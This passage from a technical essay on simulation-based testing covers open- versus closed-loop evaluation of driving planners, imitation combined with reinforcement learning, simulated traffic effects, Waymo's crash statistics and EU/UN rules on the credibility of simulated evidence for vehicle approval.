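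A developer probably cannot determine δ without real trials. A second simulator may share the first one's errors. Real trials of an earlier controller help only if the gap is similar for the current one, but in the GSWorld experiments even the direction of the error depended on where the controller had been trained. Real trials of the current controller would make δ largely unnecessary, since 49 runs without a failure support the same 6% bound without a simulator or any assumptions about one.

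### Untested conditions and rare failures

Matched pairs correct the simulator only for the conditions the tester drew them from. If all 50 pairs come from still air, they don't measure the simulator's error in wind, so adding their correction to 1,000 windy runs is not statistically justified. The tester would have to create wind in the real trials too. An assumed δ also applies only to particular conditions, because a limit that is reasonable in still air may be far too small in gusts.

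Even in the right conditions, rare failures make the correction unreliable. Suppose a controller fails in 1% of real rollouts but only 0.1% of simulated ones. In more than half of all tests with 50 pairs, neither the real nor the simulated rollouts include a failure. The correction is then zero, and the estimated failure rate is about 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. The usual standard error of the correction is also zero, so the result looks more precise than it is. In most of the other tests, a single real failure adds 2 percentage points, which makes the estimate too high. The estimator is unbiased on average over many tests, but a developer who runs only one will probably get an estimate far from the true rate.

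An exact interval avoids false precision, but showing that the simulator misses failures in no more than 0.1% of rollouts would take about 3,000 real trials, even if every trial succeeded.

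## Automated driving: simulated tests, road records and approval rules

Driving researchers have more material than most for comparing simulated results with real ones. Few robot developers can run 3,000 real trials, but driverless taxis cover millions of miles a week on public roads. Driving researchers also have large simulators and controllers that learned from recordings of human drivers.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

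Researchers in automated driving call the controller that chooses a car's path and speed a planner. An open-loop test replays a recorded drive. At each moment the planner proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the tester measures how far that path is from the one the human driver took. The car keeps following the recording whatever the planner proposes. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car as the planner chooses, and the planner makes its next choice from wherever the car ends up.

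Suppose a planner drifts 10 centimetres to the right every second and never corrects. In an open-loop test, its error one second ahead is always 10 centimetres, because each prediction starts from the human's recorded path. In a closed-loop test, the car is a metre off course after ten seconds. An open-loop distance error, like a validation loss, therefore doesn't measure how errors accumulate.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. *NuPlan* (2021) introduced a benchmark with both kinds of test, based on recorded driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found on this benchmark that learned planners predicted the human driver's path well in open-loop tests but struggled to drive safely in closed-loop tests, while rule-based planners showed the opposite pattern. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports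 the same reversal. The highest closed-loop scores in that paper came from a planner based on IDM, a short formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead.

Distance errors also penalise good driving that differs from the recording, such as waiting behind a cyclist whom the human overtook. *NAVSIM* (2024) instead simulates each proposed path and scores it for collisions, progress and similar measures. The planner's actions still don't affect its later inputs, but these scores agreed with nuPlan's closed-loop results better than distance errors did.

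*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.90 across the eight planners with complete results on both, but with so few planners, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. Some planners ranked differently on the two benchmarks, partly because very cautious driving scores well on NAVSIM but leads to time-outs in closed loop. Bench2Drive also runs in the CARLA simulator, and according to *LaWanle* (2026), controllers can overfit to CARLA's game-engine images and few scripted scenes. Agreement with Bench2Drive is therefore only weak evidence of good driving on real roads.

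*DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners and also found that distance error and closed-loop driving ranked them differently. VAD had the smallest distance error, but UniAD drove best in closed loop, with a success rate of 47%. AD-MLP came last in both rankings. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends supporting any claim with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which the traffic reacts.

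### Imitation with and without reinforcement learning

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested whether reinforcement learning makes an imitation-learned driver safer in dangerous scenes. Most of them worked at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. They split more than 100,000 miles of San Francisco driving into 10-second segments and used a classifier to estimate how likely one of Waymo's planners was to have a collision or near miss in each. They then sorted the segments by this estimate.

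Their method trains a controller π to maximise

E[total reward] + λ E[log π(a|s)].

The first average is over the controller's own simulated driving, and the second is over the recordings. The second rises as the controller gives more probability to the human's action a in state s. The weight λ sets the balance between them. The reward consists only of penalties for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, so the controller has to learn everything else about good driving from the recordings.

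The table gives averages over three training runs on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road. MGAIL, a method related to GAIL, trains the controller in the simulator, so the controller learns from the results of its own actions. The last column instead covers all segments and compares the distance the controller travelled with the human's.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered |
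|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of segments, the combined method failed 55% less often than plain cloning and 38% less often than MGAIL. With only three training runs per method, a t-test on the difference from MGAIL gives a p-value of about 0.09. But the combined method also failed less often than MGAIL on these segments after training on all the data (3.72% versus 7.28%).

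Over all segments, MGAIL failed slightly less often than the combined method. After training on all the data, the gap was wider, with failure rates of 2.48% for MGAIL and 3.35% for the combined method. Reinforcement learning therefore helped most in dangerous scenes and may have done some harm in ordinary traffic. The combined controller also covered 12% less distance than the human, and driving slowly can itself prevent collisions. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the controller cover much more distance without a large loss of safety.

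Dangerous scenes remain difficult for learned planners. *LaWanle* cites a comparison on 28 kinds of safety-critical event, in which the best of 20 learned controllers succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. It also cites a study in which the simulated car faced a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle, as in European crash-avoidance tests, and UniAD and VAD collided in 89% and 93% of runs.

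### Simulated traffic

In Lu and colleagues' simulator, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes where the human did not, the recorded car behind may drive into it. *NuPlan* notes that vehicles that don't react in this way caused the vast majority of interventions in an earlier closed-loop simulation.

Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures from each of two controllers by cause. In 15 of the combined controller's failures, a recorded vehicle hit the car because the car had departed from the recording, compared with 6 of MGAIL's. If the same shares held across the hardest 1% of segments, leaving out these collisions would increase the combined controller's advantage over MGAIL from 38% to about 55%. The 55% figure is probably too high, because an unexpected stop can also cause a crash when the other driver does react.

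Modelled traffic can make a risky merge look safe if its drivers react faster than people do. For example, a tested car might merge at 10 metres per second, 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. If the car behind replays a recording, it keeps its speed and hits the tested car 2 seconds later. A modelled driver who reacts at once can avoid the collision by braking at only 1.25 metres per second squared, so the test counts the merge as safe. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react has 2.5 metres left and must brake hard, at 5 metres per second squared.

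The choice of simulated traffic can also change the result of a comparison between safety filters. Recorded cars will often hit a car whose filter brakes too readily, while in traffic that gives way very readily, the same unnecessary braking only delays the car. Modelled traffic may also favour a particular planner. In *Towards learning-based planning*, the reactive vehicles followed a formula similar to the IDM planner's, which may have given that planner an unfair advantage.

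### The road record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, using police reports and estimates of miles driven. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most.

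The table includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The crash counts are derived from the company's published percentages. The 95% intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts, assuming the human rate is known.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
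| Serious injury or death | 3 | about 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | about 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | about 1,020 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

These intervals account for chance in the number of Waymo's crashes, but not for errors in the comparison. For example, the human rate for any injury assumes that police reports miss 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human group also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little, since an insurance study over 25 million miles found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

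The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reached a smaller figure in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers judged which crashes were serious enough for a police report and counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% below the human rate. The interval is about 59% to 75%, allowing only for uncertainty in the count of 64 crashes.

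Waymo's reductions differ widely by type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, made this breakdown earlier, at 56.7 million miles. In the latest figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human rate, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it and make up nearly half of the injury crashes that remain. Waymo does not separate crashes in which its car was hit from behind from those in which it hit the car ahead. Both kinds depend heavily on how the following driver reacts, and recorded traffic and overly polite simulated traffic are least reliable at reproducing those reactions.

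A road record can test a simulated prediction only if both measure the same outcome. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone, so its road record cannot yet test this prediction, although its low rate of serious crashes is consistent with it. The reconstructions also include only crashes that human drivers had, so they could not reveal a new kind of crash caused by the software.

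### Why fleet records cannot isolate one component

A low crash rate results from the whole service, including the sensors, driving software, remote staff who help in unusual situations, and choice of streets. Waymo pools most of its miles across software releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes for each release. The service also expanded to new areas as the software changed. The record has no comparison group of cars that drove the same streets at the same time without a particular safety filter, or with a controller trained by imitation alone.

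A company could create such a group by randomly assigning two software versions to cars in the same city. If one version has the present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and a new filter lowers it by 20%, each version would have to drive about 530 million miles to give the test 80% power at the 5% significance level. That is nearly twice Waymo's entire record. If the filter halved the rate, about 70 million miles per version would be enough. Near misses and hard braking are more frequent, so measuring them would take fewer miles, but the company would have to show that they predict injuries.

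### What authorities ask of simulated evidence

In the European Union, a manufacturer that uses simulation to support the approval of a driverless car has to show that the simulator is credible. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, published on EUR-Lex, requires the manufacturer to

- state the simulator's assumptions and limits, and justify how large a difference from real results is acceptable;
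- check the code, estimate numerical errors and find the parameters that affect the results most;
- compare simulated and real measurements in scenarios that cover as much as possible of the conditions in which the simulator will test the car;
- work out how uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model affects the results, and add suitable safety margins;
- document the competence of the teams that validate and use the simulator;
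- store each version used for certification, and make sure that random runs can be repeated exactly.

The authority checks these documents and may carry out physical tests. Its assessment determines the uses for which the simulator counts as evidence. Under the credibility rules, manufacturers should also compare different modelling approaches where possible. This can reveal an error that varying the parameters of a single model would miss.

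The credibility rules set no numerical limit on the simulator's error and no minimum number of runs. The manufacturer proposes the measures and thresholds, so the rigor of the assessment depends largely on how critically the authority examines them. A threshold based only on correlation, for example, would allow the systematic errors seen in the robot-arm comparisons.

The regulation also uses the term "closed loop" more narrowly than many researchers do. In its closed-loop tests, simulated objects respond to the car, and it gives a system interacting with recorded traffic as an example of an open-loop test. Lu and colleagues called their tests closed-loop because the car moved according to its own actions, but the tests could count as open-loop under the regulation because the surrounding traffic was recorded.

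In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation but left the credibility rules unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking so that manufacturers can sell these systems in unlimited numbers. Other driverless vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year.

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. They are a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, and a parallel global technical regulation. Countries such as the United States must decide whether to adopt the technical regulation into national law, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

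UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria and that an automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe drafts that relied less on pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring after approval, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, and a safety case (a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk). Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that, under the draft global version of the rules, authorities could demand demonstrations or further tests if the simulated evidence did not convince them.

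Technical standards are developing alongside these rules. In October 2026, ISO published a scheme for qualifying complete virtual test environments in open-loop and closed-loop use (ISO, 2026).

The EU regulation also requires the manufacturer to show every year that the system's performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before approval. The number of miles driven limits how much this yearly report can establish. If 1,500 cars each drove 40,000 miles a year and had Waymo's crash rates, the manufacturer could expect about 40 injury crashes, enough to estimate that rate to within roughly a third. It could expect fewer than one crash with a serious injury, so a year's record would provide almost no evidence of whether the simulator had predicted such crashes correctly.
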